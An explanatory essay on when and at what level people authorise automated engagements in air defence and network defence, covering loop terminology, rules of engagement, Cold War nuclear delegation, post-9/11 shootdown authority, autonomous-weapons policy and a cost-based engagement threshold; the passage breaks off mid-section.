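# When humans authorise automated engagements in air defence and cyber response

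## What does it mean to authorise an engagement before, during or after it?

Air defence uses radars to find attacking aircraft, missiles and drones, and guns, missiles or fighters to bring them down. Some attacks leave a person only seconds to consider them, so armed forces have long let computers do part of the job. Organisations that defend computer networks have a similar problem, because malicious software can spread through a building before anyone has read the first alert. In both fields people still authorise what the machines do, but they often do it months ahead by setting a rule, or review the case only the next morning.

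An *engagement* is an act of force or disruption against a specific target, such as firing at an aircraft or acting against a computer system.

### One missile, from detection to assessment

Suppose a cruise missile is flying towards a port defended by a battery of surface-to-air missiles. The battery first detects it as a radar echo, but can't fire at an echo alone. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for all the American services, describes a *track* as a digital representation of an object, created only after a computer process or a human operator has evaluated the echoes. The track gives the battery the cruise missile's position, speed and heading.

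The next step is to classify the object as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown, which the military calls identification. If it looks hostile, the crew or the computer works out what it threatens and picks a launcher, and the decision to fire follows. The interceptor flies out and hits or misses. The last step is assessment, which means checking whether the attacking missile is still coming and, if there is time, shooting again. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Joint Air Defence* (2003), which the ministry withdrew in 2019, sets out much the same sequence, so it is neither new nor specifically American.

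A person can decide at three points along this line.

The earliest authorisation comes before anyone has launched the attacking missile. Someone writes down the conditions under which the battery may fire, for example at any object that approaches from the sea below a certain height and above a certain speed without giving a friendly code. Those conditions are the *engagement threshold*. The decision to permit engagements that meet them is *prior authorisation*, and whoever makes it does not know what objects will appear.

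The next chance falls between classification and launch, and it comes in two forms. With *authorisation at the moment of action*, a person looks at this particular track and says yes before anything leaves the launcher. With a *supervisory veto*, the system goes ahead unless a person stops it in time. From the operator's chair these can look nearly identical, with the same screen and the same track. They come apart when the operator freezes, or is looking elsewhere, or just can't make up her mind. Where the system needs a yes, her silence lets the missile through. Where it needs a no, her silence fires the interceptor. So a hesitant operator who must approve each shot will tend to produce *missed engagements*, real threats that nobody stopped in time, while a hesitant operator with a veto will tend to produce *wrong engagements*, shots at something that was no threat. (Whether anyone can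 use a veto properly in a few seconds is a separate and empirical question.)

The last stage is *review after the action*, when people examine what happened in order to correct the rule or assign responsibility. They can change the threshold for later engagements, but they can't recall an interceptor that has already been launched.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Public debate about automated weapons mostly uses three stock phrases for the human's role, and Verney and Vinçotte (2021) give typical definitions of them in *Human-On-the-Loop*. Both are retired French air force officers who advise Airbus on future combat aircraft, so they have a professional stake in delegation to machines. A human is "in the loop" when they develop the options, perhaps with help from software, then choose one and carry it out. A human is "on the loop" when the machine proposes an option and proceeds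 under supervision, and the human can choose another or refuse. A human is "out of the loop" when the machine works out a solution and executes it without human intervention. Verney and Vinçotte want this last case to stay exceptional. They give anti-missile defence as one exception because, they argue, people there can no longer apply sound judgement.

In the terms used above, "in the loop" is authorisation at the moment of action, "on the loop" is a supervisory veto, and "out of the loop" is prior authorisation with nothing after it until the review. The phrases obscure some of the human decisions involved, and none of them refers to review. A supervised system can fire unprompted only because somebody permitted that beforehand, so "on the loop" also involves prior authorisation. Verney and Vinçotte's conditions for "out of the loop" (fixed rules, vetted design and extensive simulation)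 amount to human decisions made in advance, although the phrase suggests that nobody decided anything.

Official language has similar gaps. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the most commonly cited definition of an autonomous weapon, from a U.S. Department of Defense directive: a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Because of the word "further", the test applies only after the operator has done his part. A system whose supervisor holds a veto also meets the definition, since it can fire if the supervisor does nothing. The paper also reports that the United Nations expert group on these weapons has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but neither phrase specifies when the judgement has to happen.

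In *The Hour That Worked* (2026), a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Burak Oktenli argues that people should exercise their judgement before an operation, when they have information and time, so that they do not have to improvise it at machine speed. His model is the American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, where planners had matched weapons to targets long before the crews took off. He adds that this was not *pre-delegation*, the advance transfer of authority to engage from a higher to a lower level of command. The raid also differs greatly from air defence because its planners knew which buildings they meant to hit and could check each of them, while people defending a port can only check a rule before a target appears.

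### Rules of engagement and the words for opening fire

*Rules of engagement* are orders that state when, against whom and with what force a unit may act. Two common triggers are a *hostile act*, which is an attack or other use of force, and *hostile intent*, which is evidence that an attack is imminent. Many rules allow a unit to fire first if there is hostile intent. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, American unit commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their unit against either, using proportionate force and trying to de-escalate if time allows.

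This right of unit self-defence underlies every other rule, so a crew that believes it is under attack already has permission to fire. The scope of the right is less clear. The Joint Chiefs of Staff extend it to other American forces nearby. The U.S. Air Force cautions that it may or may not cover the defence of others, and that special instructions normally settle this. A battery that protects a port or a city therefore needs authority beyond self-defence to do its ordinary job.

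It also needs a way to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. *Identification friend or foe* (IFF) is a coded radio exchange in which a transmitter on the ground or on another aircraft sends a question, and equipment on a friendly aircraft sends back the right answer. A right answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no answer is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because equipment breaks and crews set wrong codes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore want airspace plans to include procedures for bringing home aircraft that cannot identify themselves. Air defence crews can also sort aircraft by behaviour. An aircraft that keeps to the agreed corridor, height and timing counts as friendly, and one that strays may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it.

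*FM 3-01* (2020), the U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defence, turns this into criteria that a crew can apply. Aircraft may count as hostile if they begin to attack, appear to be in an attack posture, or fail to give the friendly code. A drone may count as hostile just for watching friendly forces. Ballistic missiles generally count as hostile, and the Army wants the rules for them to be based on their distinctive trajectory. These criteria require very different amounts of judgement, since a computer can measure a ballistic trajectory, but whether an aircraft appears to be in an attack posture is an interpretation that people can get wrong.

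On top of the criteria sits a *weapons control status*, which a commander sets for an area and a period of time:

- *Weapons hold*: fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.
- *Weapons tight*: fire only at targets identified as hostile. The U.S. Army calls this the normal status.
- *Weapons free*: fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

Weapons tight and weapons free differ only in how the crew may treat an unknown track. Under weapons tight, they may not fire until they have grounds to call it hostile, whereas weapons free lets them fire unless they have grounds to call it friendly. Changing the status takes one word over the radio and shifts the burden of proof for every track that appears while the new status lasts, which makes it about the briefest form of prior authorisation.

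Separate orders apply to single targets, and their names are easy to confuse. "Engage" directs or authorises an attack on a designated target. "Cease fire" stops the firing sequence but lets missiles already in the air continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop those missiles too, if technically possible. American batteries of Patriot, the Army's longer-range surface-to-air missile system, also have "engage hold", which prevents the system from engaging a chosen track on its own in automatic mode. This allows operators to veto an automatic engagement of one target, although the Army mainly uses it to avoid firing at the same target twice.

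### Which human?

The human who authorises an engagement may be a lieutenant in a control cabin or a president, so this section distinguishes three levels. The *crew* are the people who work the radar and the launchers, with their immediate commander. *Operational command* means the officers who run air defence across a region. The *political level* is heads of government, ministers and their immediate councils. In the American system, the Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules of engagement, the commander of the joint force approves the rules for the theatre, and an area air defence commander runs the defence under those rules. For the ground-based interceptors that protect the United States from long-range ballistic missiles, the authority to fire originates with the President.

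Below the political level, the U.S. Army distinguishes three modes of control, including centralised and decentralised control. Under centralised control, the crew must ask a higher headquarters for permission to fire. Under decentralised control, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat as normal, the higher headquarters watches and steps in only by exception. British doctrine called this kind of supervision "control by veto". The term referred to one officer stopping another officer's unit, so vetoes are not unique to automated systems.

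In Army usage, "autonomous operations" describes a unit that has lost all communications with its headquarters, and whose commander then takes full responsibility for firing under the existing rules. The term can mislead outsiders because it refers to the unit's isolation, not to automation. Soldiers in an autonomous unit may be aiming by eye, and a Patriot in automatic mode may still have a general watching it.

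Permission to prepare can also be given separately from permission to fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the first "commit authority". It allows a battery to track and target an object, or a fighter to be sent towards it, while someone more senior keeps the decision to shoot. One of their reasons for keeping that decision at a senior level is the risk that a lower-level command escalates a conflict by accident. This also saves time, because the crew can finish the mechanical work before the decision arrives.

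### How many seconds are there?

In a hypothetical example, a radar first detects a missile 30 km away, flying straight at the battery at 700 metres per second. The battery must hit it while it is still at least 5 km away, using an interceptor that flies at 1,000 metres per second.

The missile takes about 36 seconds to cover the 25 km to the 5 km line (25,000 m ÷ 700 m/s). The interceptor needs 5 seconds to reach that line, so it must launch at least 5 seconds before the missile gets there. If forming a reliable track takes another 10 seconds, about 21 seconds remain for classification, any call to a headquarters and the decision itself.

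That allows for one shot. Suppose the commander wants time to see whether the first interceptor missed and then fire another, and the check takes 3 seconds. The first interception must now happen about 10.6 km out, 8 seconds before the missile reaches the 5 km line, and the first interceptor takes longer to get that far. The commander's time for the first decision therefore falls from 21 seconds to about 7.

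Changing the target or the detection range changes the answer much more. In the table, the single shot, the 5 km line, the 5 seconds of interceptor flight and the 10 seconds for a track stay the same.

| Object | Speed | First detected at | Time to reach 5 km | Left for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 700 m/s | 30 km | 36 s | 21 s |
| Missile, detected late | 700 m/s | 20 km | 21 s | 6 s |
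| Slow drone | 50 m/s | 30 km | 500 s | about 8 minutes |
| Slow drone, detected late | 50 m/s | 10 km | 100 s | 85 s |
| Airliner | 250 m/s | 30 km | 100 s | 85 s |
| Airliner, detected by long-range radar | 250 m/s | 200 km | 780 s | nearly 13 minutes |

Late detection of drones is a realistic worry because, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, traditional early-warning systems have trouble finding and tracking small, slow ones. Even so, 85 seconds is a different kind of problem from 6 seconds. In eight or thirteen minutes, a crew can telephone civil air traffic control, try the radio again, or ask for a fighter to go and look. Many air defence decisions allow this much time, so the need for speed cannot justify leaving a person out of them.

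In practice, the level of authorisation roughly follows the time available. The U.S. Army lets its short-range units, which shoot at rockets and small drones, fire without going through the chain of command, because those targets leave too little time. When Patriot crews engage aircraft, they typically act on orders from a higher authority. But crews must judge how long they have to act when they are not yet sure what the target is. If they mistake an airliner for an attacking missile, they will act as though they have only the missile's 21 seconds, even if the airliner's real speed would allow more.

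### The same choice on a computer network

An office laptop starts replacing thousands of shared files with scrambled copies, as ransomware does. A monitoring program detects the pattern and cuts the laptop off from the network. This is a small engagement too, against a machine the defenders own.

The head of security gave prior authorisation when she switched the rule on and set its threshold, perhaps 500 altered files in a minute. She could have had the program alert an analyst and wait for approval, but at that rate another 5,000 files would be altered during a ten-minute wait. Or she could have given the analyst thirty seconds to veto the program's action before it went ahead.

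The next morning somebody examines the laptop. If an accountant was only converting an archive to a new format, the program has made a wrong engagement, and the damage is a lost evening's work and some annoyance. The analyst reconnects the machine and raises the threshold. But some cyber defences act inside other people's computers. These defences need different permissions, and reconnecting a machine may not undo their effects.

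## Who may authorise an engagement, and how far down has that power been passed?

In April 1956 President Dwight D. Eisenhower gave American air defence commanders permission to fire nuclear weapons at attacking bombers without asking him first. Until then, any use of a nuclear weapon had required the President's explicit permission. The National Security Archive (2010), a research institute in Washington, has published many of the once-secret papers, which reveal much of the authority he delegated, to whom, and with what misgivings.

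### Nuclear weapons against bombers

Anti-aircraft weapons of the 1950s had trouble hitting high, fast bombers, but the blast from a nuclear warhead could destroy an aircraft that the missile had missed. In February 1955 a panel of outside experts under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended that nuclear warheads become "the major armament" of American air defence. The panel wanted to hit bombers as far from their targets as possible, and it doubted that anyone could get the President's permission in the hectic period after the first warning. It therefore asked for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". Eisenhower signed the authorisation fourteen months later, before any of the weapons had entered service. The first, a rocket called Genie that fighters carried, entered service in January 1957.

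Eisenhower meant to keep the arrangement secret. But in September 1957 *U.S. News and World Report* asked General Earle Partridge, who ran continental air defence, whether he needed the President's permission to fire an atomic rocket. Partridge said he did, and that the President had already given him permission to use any weapon he had "if there is a hostile aircraft in the system". He added that his staff would probably be on the telephone to people when the weapon went off. According to the interview's headline, there would be two hours' warning of an attack. That would be enough time to telephone the President if the lines held and he could be found, so the delegation seems to have rested less on reaction time than on doubts about communications and the wish to fire early.

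Eisenhower soon extended advance authority to other emergencies, such as a sudden Soviet attack on major American forces in Europe, but with tighter conditions. A February 1957 draft of the *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, summarised by Wellerstein (2020), let a commander act only if he could not get a decision from the President or judged that there was no time for one. He could not use nuclear weapons against a minor attack, had to limit their size and number to what the military targets required, and had to report to the President immediately. In the final instructions, the authority also lapsed as soon as the commander could reach the President or a successor (Burr 2001).

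The conditions were looser for bombers. According to a 1964 summary by McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, senior commanders could use nuclear weapons without consulting the President only against threatening military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers. In most other cases they had to make every effort to consult him first, as far as the survival of their command allowed. The National Security Archive, in a separate collection of the papers, describes the defensive use as "almost automatic". Eisenhower had called advance authority against military targets far from civilians "a very much less serious matter".

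One of the wider conditions is odd. In the heavily censored *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Atlantic commander that he could assume an attack on the United States only once he had established, by set procedures, that communications were impossible. They meant this as a restriction. But it also let him treat a dead line as evidence of an attack, and lines go dead for dull reasons too. (IFF has the same weakness.)

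### From the President to a base in Greenland

Eisenhower did not want the authority to use nuclear weapons delegated far down the chain of command. In June 1958 he told officials that giving it to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", although he accepted that a fast response might need more delegation. He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the wider instructions. That December he insisted that they not pass the authority on to, for example, the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe without his specific approval. According to Burr, Eisenhower tightened the drafts himself so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation".

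Authority for ordinary engagements had passed much further down. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, recorded the rules in force at the end of 1957 in an official history. Censors have released only part of it, and the released passages do not concern nuclear weapons specifically. In an American sector, a division commander set the weapons control status for the anti-aircraft units. If the sector lost all communications, the local anti-aircraft commander could set it himself. A more junior officer, the senior director at a control centre, could order a temporary halt to firing so that friendly aircraft could pass through. The division commander then had to confirm the halt immediately. If the batteries received no confirmation, the halt lapsed automatically and they could fire again.

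At Thule, the American base in Greenland, authority passed down one more level. Communications between Thule and Pepperrell, an air base in Newfoundland, were limited and unreliable, so the commander of the local air defence group served as deputy to the division commander and could order an engagement himself after making every effort, within a reasonable time, to contact his superior. These rules came from a temporary regulation of December 1953, which neither the State Department nor Denmark, which owned the territory, had approved. The Joint Chiefs declined to approve it in 1957 because diplomats were still preparing to negotiate with the Danes, but that August the air defence commander told the division to keep using it.

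Canada had more say. An American division commander who wanted to engage a target over Canada needed permission from the Canadian sector commander, who would normally authorise one designated target at a time. The rule for nuclear weapons was different. Under an agreement that took effect on 30 June 1959, American interceptors could carry nuclear rockets into Canadian airspace whenever NORAD's commander declared a state of readiness. An earlier agreement had required a formal air defence warning first. NORAD learned of the new agreement in August, more than a month after it took effect.

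Britain nearly received part of this authority. In *Request for Authority to Provide Atomic Weapons for U.K. Air Defense Forces* (1959), Secretary of State Christian Herter and the Secretary of Defense asked Eisenhower to let Royal Air Force fighters carry the nuclear Genie rocket. Americans could keep custody of the warheads for British bombers and ballistic missiles until the President released them. They argued that this couldn't work for interceptors, which might have to act before his answer arrived. Under their proposal, the RAF would declare an alert and later declare a target hostile. The American commander in Europe would have to confirm both declarations, though a representative could confirm the second for him. Nobody at the political level would have decided whether to fire on a particular aircraft.

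### What the delegation looked like in a crisis

The historian Christopher Bright, whose book accompanies the Archive's papers, suggests that these may have been among the most dangerous nuclear weapons of the Cold War. They made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal in 1961 and stood at sites all over the country, and commanders already had permission to use them. Bright raises inadvertent use as a possibility, not as a recorded near miss, but the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gives his worry some support.

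American planners had not expected bombers from the south, so General John Gerhart, then NORAD's commander, sent a battalion of Nike-Hercules missiles to the Miami area. The rules for Florida allowed only conventional explosives. Gerhart thought it "imperative to use weapons with maximum kill capability" if Soviet bombers came from Cuba, and he asked the Joint Chiefs whether his advance authority still held. He also pointed out that Nike-Hercules units in most places had no conventional warheads.

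The Joint Chiefs confirmed that Florida was to stay non-nuclear, unless a "pattern of actions elsewhere" indicated an attack. One of the generals in their war room then asked whether the batteries across the country really had so few conventional warheads. For the most part they did, came the answer: two at each of 34 sites. (The battalion on its way to Florida had conventional warheads on all 72 of its missiles.)

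Senior officials wanted to limit the first response to conventional weapons without realising how far the plans and deployments depended on nuclear ones. Eisenhower had made the original decision six years earlier, under a different threat, and the armed forces had since bought and deployed equipment to suit it. By 1962 the Joint Chiefs could withdraw the permission by telegram, but doing so would have left the batteries at most sites with almost nothing to fire. Delegating authority also shapes what people build and train for, so a leader may later be unable to take it back quickly.

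Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to correct the arrangement. In 1964 the Republican presidential candidate, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about the delegation of nuclear authority, and President Johnson denied that any existed. Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

### Congress asks for a human decision

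Three decades after Eisenhower's authorisation, Congress took the opposite approach. In 1983 President Reagan had started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme to defend against Soviet ballistic missiles. Some of the proposed weapons would orbit the Earth and hit missiles during the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when the rocket engines are still burning. The missile is easy to see then and has not yet released its warheads and decoys.

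Section 224 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987) forbids federal agencies to plan, fund or support command systems for missile defence in the boost or post-boost phase that could start firing "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". (In the post-boost phase, a small upper stage releases the warheads one by one.) The act doesn't explain the rule, but the problem was well known. At a Senate hearing in April 1984, officials had acknowledged that a boost-phase defence might have to act before anyone could reach the President, and senators did not like the idea of a computer making the first move in a nuclear war.

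Suppose a rocket's engines burn for 180 seconds, satellites need 45 seconds to detect it and form a track, and an interceptor in orbit needs 100 seconds to reach it. That leaves 35 seconds to decide, or 95 if the engines burn for 240 seconds. If they burn for only 120, the interceptor arrives 25 seconds too late even if no people are involved in the decision. Cutting the time people take to decide therefore helps only when the interceptor could arrive in time but a slower decision would make it late.

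An officer at a console could authorise an engagement within 35 seconds, but a president almost certainly could not unless he were already on the line. Congress did not define "appropriate level of authority", which could mean the President, a four-star general or the captain on shift. If nobody above the captain can act in time, officials can call the captain the appropriate level and comply with the law.

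The word "affirmative" is stricter and seems to rule out a supervisory veto. But the sentence doesn't specify whether a human has to decide on each missile. During a crisis, a president might order the defence into automatic mode for the next twelve hours and argue that this order was his affirmative decision. On that reading, section 224 permits both prior authorisation and a supervisory veto. The more natural reading is that a person must decide at the time the firing starts, since Congress restricted the power to *initiate* fire, but the other reading is still arguable.

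Section 224 regulates what agencies develop and pay for, not what a commander does in wartime with a system that already exists. It does not cover interceptors that hit warheads in space or on their way down, or defences against aircraft, cruise missiles or drones.

A Government Publishing Office compilation dated February 2025, which includes amendments to the 1987 act up to January 2011, still lists the section with no note of repeal. The section was therefore still law when the current American missile defence programme began. The compilation is too old to show whether the defence acts for fiscal 2026 and 2027 changed the section, so its present status is unconfirmed.

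### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is a planned missile shield over the whole United States. President Trump started the programme with an executive order in January 2025, which called for large numbers of orbiting interceptors that could hit missiles in the boost phase. Congress had this kind of defence in mind in 1987, and the number of seconds available for a decision has not grown since.

The Pentagon's general statements about human control apply to Golden Dome only by implication. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes a Pentagon official promising that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The remarks came in response to questions about targeting doctrine and don't specify a rank, a deadline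 or a kind of target. Taken literally, the promise would require a person to approve each boost-phase shot. But officials could instead treat switching the system on as the critical operational decision.

The doctrine that prompted the questions, a Joint Staff targeting manual revised in April 2026 but not published, points towards less human involvement. According to Bloomberg, the manual describes current practice as systems "in which a human initiates actions" and expects a move to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but warns that reliance on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. In a boost-phase defence, a human monitor who can only stop an engagement would not satisfy the natural reading of section 224. If that section is still in force, the Pentagon would need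 either a different design for Golden Dome or a more permissive reading of the law.

### Hijacked airliners

A hijacked airliner may stay in the air for an hour or more, and everybody on board except the hijackers is innocent. Before September 2001, American officers understood that only the President or the Secretary of Defense could order one shot down.

The 9/11 Commission Report (2004) reconstructs how an order to engage a hijacked aircraft was given on 11 September 2001. Between about 10:10 and 10:15, Vice President Dick Cheney, in a shelter under the White House, heard that the aircraft was 80 miles away and authorised fighters to engage it. He said the President had already approved this by telephone. The Commission found no written record of that call, but noted that its sources were incomplete. The President confirmed the order at about 10:20. The aircraft, United 93, had already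 crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03, and the officials were following its projected path.

At 10:31 the order reached the air defence sector that controlled the fighters. The officers in charge were unsure how the pilots over Washington and New York should carry it out, so they did not pass it on. Leaders in Washington thought the fighters above them had permission to shoot, but those pilots had been told only to identify aircraft by type and tail number.

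While pilots on official patrol lacked the permission to shoot that the White House thought they had, other fighters went up within the same hour with a wider permission. The Secret Service had asked the Air National Guard at Andrews, a base outside Washington, to send up its aircraft, and relayed word that they could shoot. The general at Andrews sent his pilots up "weapons free", which left the decision to the lead pilot in the air. This went around the normal chain of command, and the President and Vice President later told the Commission that they had not known about it.

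Delegating the authority to shoot to lower ranks would not have saved anyone on the morning of 11 September 2001, because the military did not know in time what to shoot at. The 9/11 Commission found that the military had nine minutes' notice of the first hijacking before impact and no advance notice of the other three.

The Pentagon delegated the authority anyway. The *New York Times* reported in late September 2001 that two Air Force generals, one in Florida for the continental United States and one in Alaska, could now order an airliner shot down without the President's approval. They could do this only as a last resort, if an attack was minutes away and they could not reach him or the other people above them. This nearly matches Eisenhower's formula for the wider emergencies (try to call, and act alone if you can't), and it is stricter than the authority Eisenhower gave air defence commanders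 against bombers. The delegation also goes no further than the two named generals, so a pilot has to carry out the order but does not have to decide whether to shoot down the airliner.

A German aviation security law of 2005 similarly let the Minister of Defence order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone was going to use it against people's lives and there was no other way to stop it. The Federal Constitutional Court struck this power down in February 2006 on two grounds. One concerned when the federal government may use the armed forces at home. The other was that killing innocent passengers and crew to save others treats them as objects, which violates their right to life and their human dignity, even if they will probably die soon anyway. The judges also doubted that anybody on the ground could know enough about the situation on board. The reasoning about dignity did not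 rule out shooting down an aircraft that carried only attackers, or nobody.

A second German ruling bears more directly on how senior the decision-maker must be. In 2013 the same court decided that the whole federal cabinet must approve any use of the armed forces to help with a disaster that crosses state borders, including one in the air. Even in urgent cases, the Minister of Defence may not decide alone. The judges knew that a cabinet can't assemble in the minutes a hijacking may allow, and they accepted that the state will sometimes be unable to act in time.

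In the United States, the dispute is over who may give the order to engage an aircraft, whereas in Germany no one may give it if innocent people are on board, whatever their rank and however quickly they can be reached.

### What the current rules on autonomous weapons say about timing

Most rules on autonomous weapons cover what a person must be able to do, but not who must do it or when. The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What this requires depends mostly on the meaning of "appropriate", as it does for the "appropriate level of authority" in section 224. Someone may exercise that judgement years before the shot, when approving the system and its settings, or a second before it.

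Under the directive, an "operator-supervised" weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but its designers must let the operator stop it before it does an unacceptable amount of damage. This gives the operator a supervisory veto, though some damage may occur before the operator uses it. Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before the department develops it and again before it enters service. Supervised systems that protect staffed bases, vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from these reviews, as long as they target objects and not people.

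Armed forces have used such defences for decades, so the exemption has some history behind it, and the systems still need testing and legal review. The logic is weak, though. An operator under attack by a salvo of missiles has no time for a committee, but the senior review would happen years before the attack. The less time there is for judgement at the end, the more reason there is for scrutiny at the beginning. (The directive also leaves out autonomous cyber capabilities, which come under separate authorities.)

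The provisions above come from the 2023 text, which is due or overdue for revision. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a longer Spanish version of the Bloomberg report, adds that a presidential memorandum from early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons.

British policy has been more flexible about when the human acts. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but did not require a person to watch in real time. People could also exercise control by setting the system's limits beforehand. For example, a system protecting a ship against hypersonic missiles might have to open fire faster than a human could react. The 2026 reconsideration of whether a human must select the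 target therefore starts from a policy that already permits prior authorisation, at least for defence against missiles.

States have argued about this for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) gives one reason for concern: the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. Someone who authorises air defence engagements in advance may not know this either. Before the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules would be binding.

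The conference did not settle that either. It ended early on 21 November after a night of negotiation, with an agreement to spend two more years drawing up an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend its legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiations.

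The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Brazil and six other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, and about 100 states wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Russia's procedural objections also led to several formal meetings being cancelled earlier in the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Ukraine, which is under constant drone and missile attack, was among the states that supported or would accept a binding protocol, according to LB.ua's Ukrainian report *Росія заблокувала домовленість* (2026). A government can evidently depend heavily on air defence without opposing a treaty.

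Even a strong treaty might not change much for a missile battery. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants binding rules, would ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and restrict the rest. An interceptor aimed at a missile would fall under the restrictions. One aimed at a crewed aircraft is harder to classify, because the target is a machine but the battery's operators know, or ought to know, that there are people in it. Negotiators could require a person's decision for any target that may have people on board. That rule would cover airliners and still let defences against missiles operate at their own speed.

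### How far down should it go?

Unreliable communication is a better argument for wider delegation than lack of time, which supporters usually raise first. Each person in a chain of command has to hear, understand and repeat an order while frightened. On 11 September, permission took at least a quarter of an hour to get from the White House to the air defence sector, and it went no further. Officers who already hold written authority don't have to wait for an order to reach them. Whoever writes the rule also has months to think about its limits. Eisenhower worked on the wording of his instructions for years, whereas the pilots from Andrews took off with a permission that someone had improvised and relayed by telephone.

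On 28 September 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed a memorandum to speed up approvals for counter-drone equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and that anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation. The department says the rules on operational use have not changed. It is reasonable to weigh the risk of delay, because a missed engagement can kill people too. But officials who have to justify every refusal to a higher office, and can approve with less trouble, will approve more requests, including some bad ones.

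However, a local commander often lacks the facts that matter. In 1962 the Joint Chiefs reserved nuclear weapons over Florida for use only if events elsewhere pointed to a general attack, which a battery outside Miami could not see on its radar. Similarly, when an airliner stops answering the radio, a civil control centre or the airline's office may have the explanation, and a general with authority to shoot needs someone to pass it on to him. Delegation also tends to outlast its reasons, as the stopgap rules at Thule did, and the further down it goes, the harder it is to establish who answers for a mistake.

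The level at which someone may authorise an engagement should depend on where the deciding facts are as well as on how much time there is. A crew can reasonably hold the authority to shoot at a warhead falling towards a city on a ballistic path, because there is little they would need to ask anyone. With the airliner, the important facts are elsewhere, but there are usually some minutes in which to collect them, so a senior officer or a minister can decide. The boost phase is harder because the facts are far away and there is very little time. A rocket rising from a foreign launch site may be carrying a warhead or a weather satellite. Governments announce many space launches in advance, and someone could load the schedule into the system, but an unannounced launch would still leave the officer at the console with about half a minute to decide and nobody to ask.

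## How is an engagement threshold set, and how did Patriot's fail in 2003?

Whoever holds the authority to fire, whether a general or a lieutenant, must still decide how sure to be before using it, because radar data seldom identify a track conclusively. The people who write an engagement threshold therefore also decide how uncertain a crew may be about a track's identity and still fire, usually without stating a number.

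### How sure does a crew need to be?

Let p be the probability that a track is hostile. A crew that fires risks a wrong engagement, with probability 1 − p. A crew that holds its fire risks a missed engagement, with probability p. If these mistakes cost C_wrong and C_miss, firing has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × C_wrong < p × C_miss

and collecting the p terms on one side gives the threshold:

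p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

If a wrong engagement is three times as bad as a missed one, p must exceed 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 0.75, so a crew that is 70% sure should hold its fire. If a missed engagement is three times as bad as a wrong one, the threshold drops to 0.25, and the crew may have to fire at a track that is probably harmless. That can be right, for instance, when an unidentified drone is heading for a crowded barracks, since shooting down a friendly drone by mistake would kill nobody on board.

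For simplicity, the formula assigns no loss to correct decisions, but firing uses up a scarce interceptor that the battery may need later, which is a reason to set the threshold a little higher. The formula also assumes that the interceptor always hits. Allowing for misses doesn't change the threshold if the interceptor is equally likely to hit a missile and an airliner, because the harm and the benefit of firing shrink by the same factor.

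More importantly, the formula omits the option to wait. It compares firing now with never firing, but a crew often has some spare seconds in which the aircraft may turn or slow down, or its pilot may answer the radio. As long as a later shot would still work, the crew should require more certainty to fire early.

The people who write the rule choose criteria that a radar can measure, such as speed, height and angle of descent. The value of p is then the share of tracks meeting those criteria that turn out to be hostile, and no crew calculates it during an attack. Wider criteria cover more missiles, but also more aircraft.

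### Who chooses the cost ratio?

An engineer can measure how often a descending jet looks like a missile, but deciding how many aircrew it is acceptable to endanger to protect a camp is a political choice, because it distributes danger between groups of people. This is true even when a manual states the choice as a speed in knots. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a missed engagement would mostly have harmed soldiers on the ground, while wrong engagements harmed aircrews, including British crews shot at by American batteries.

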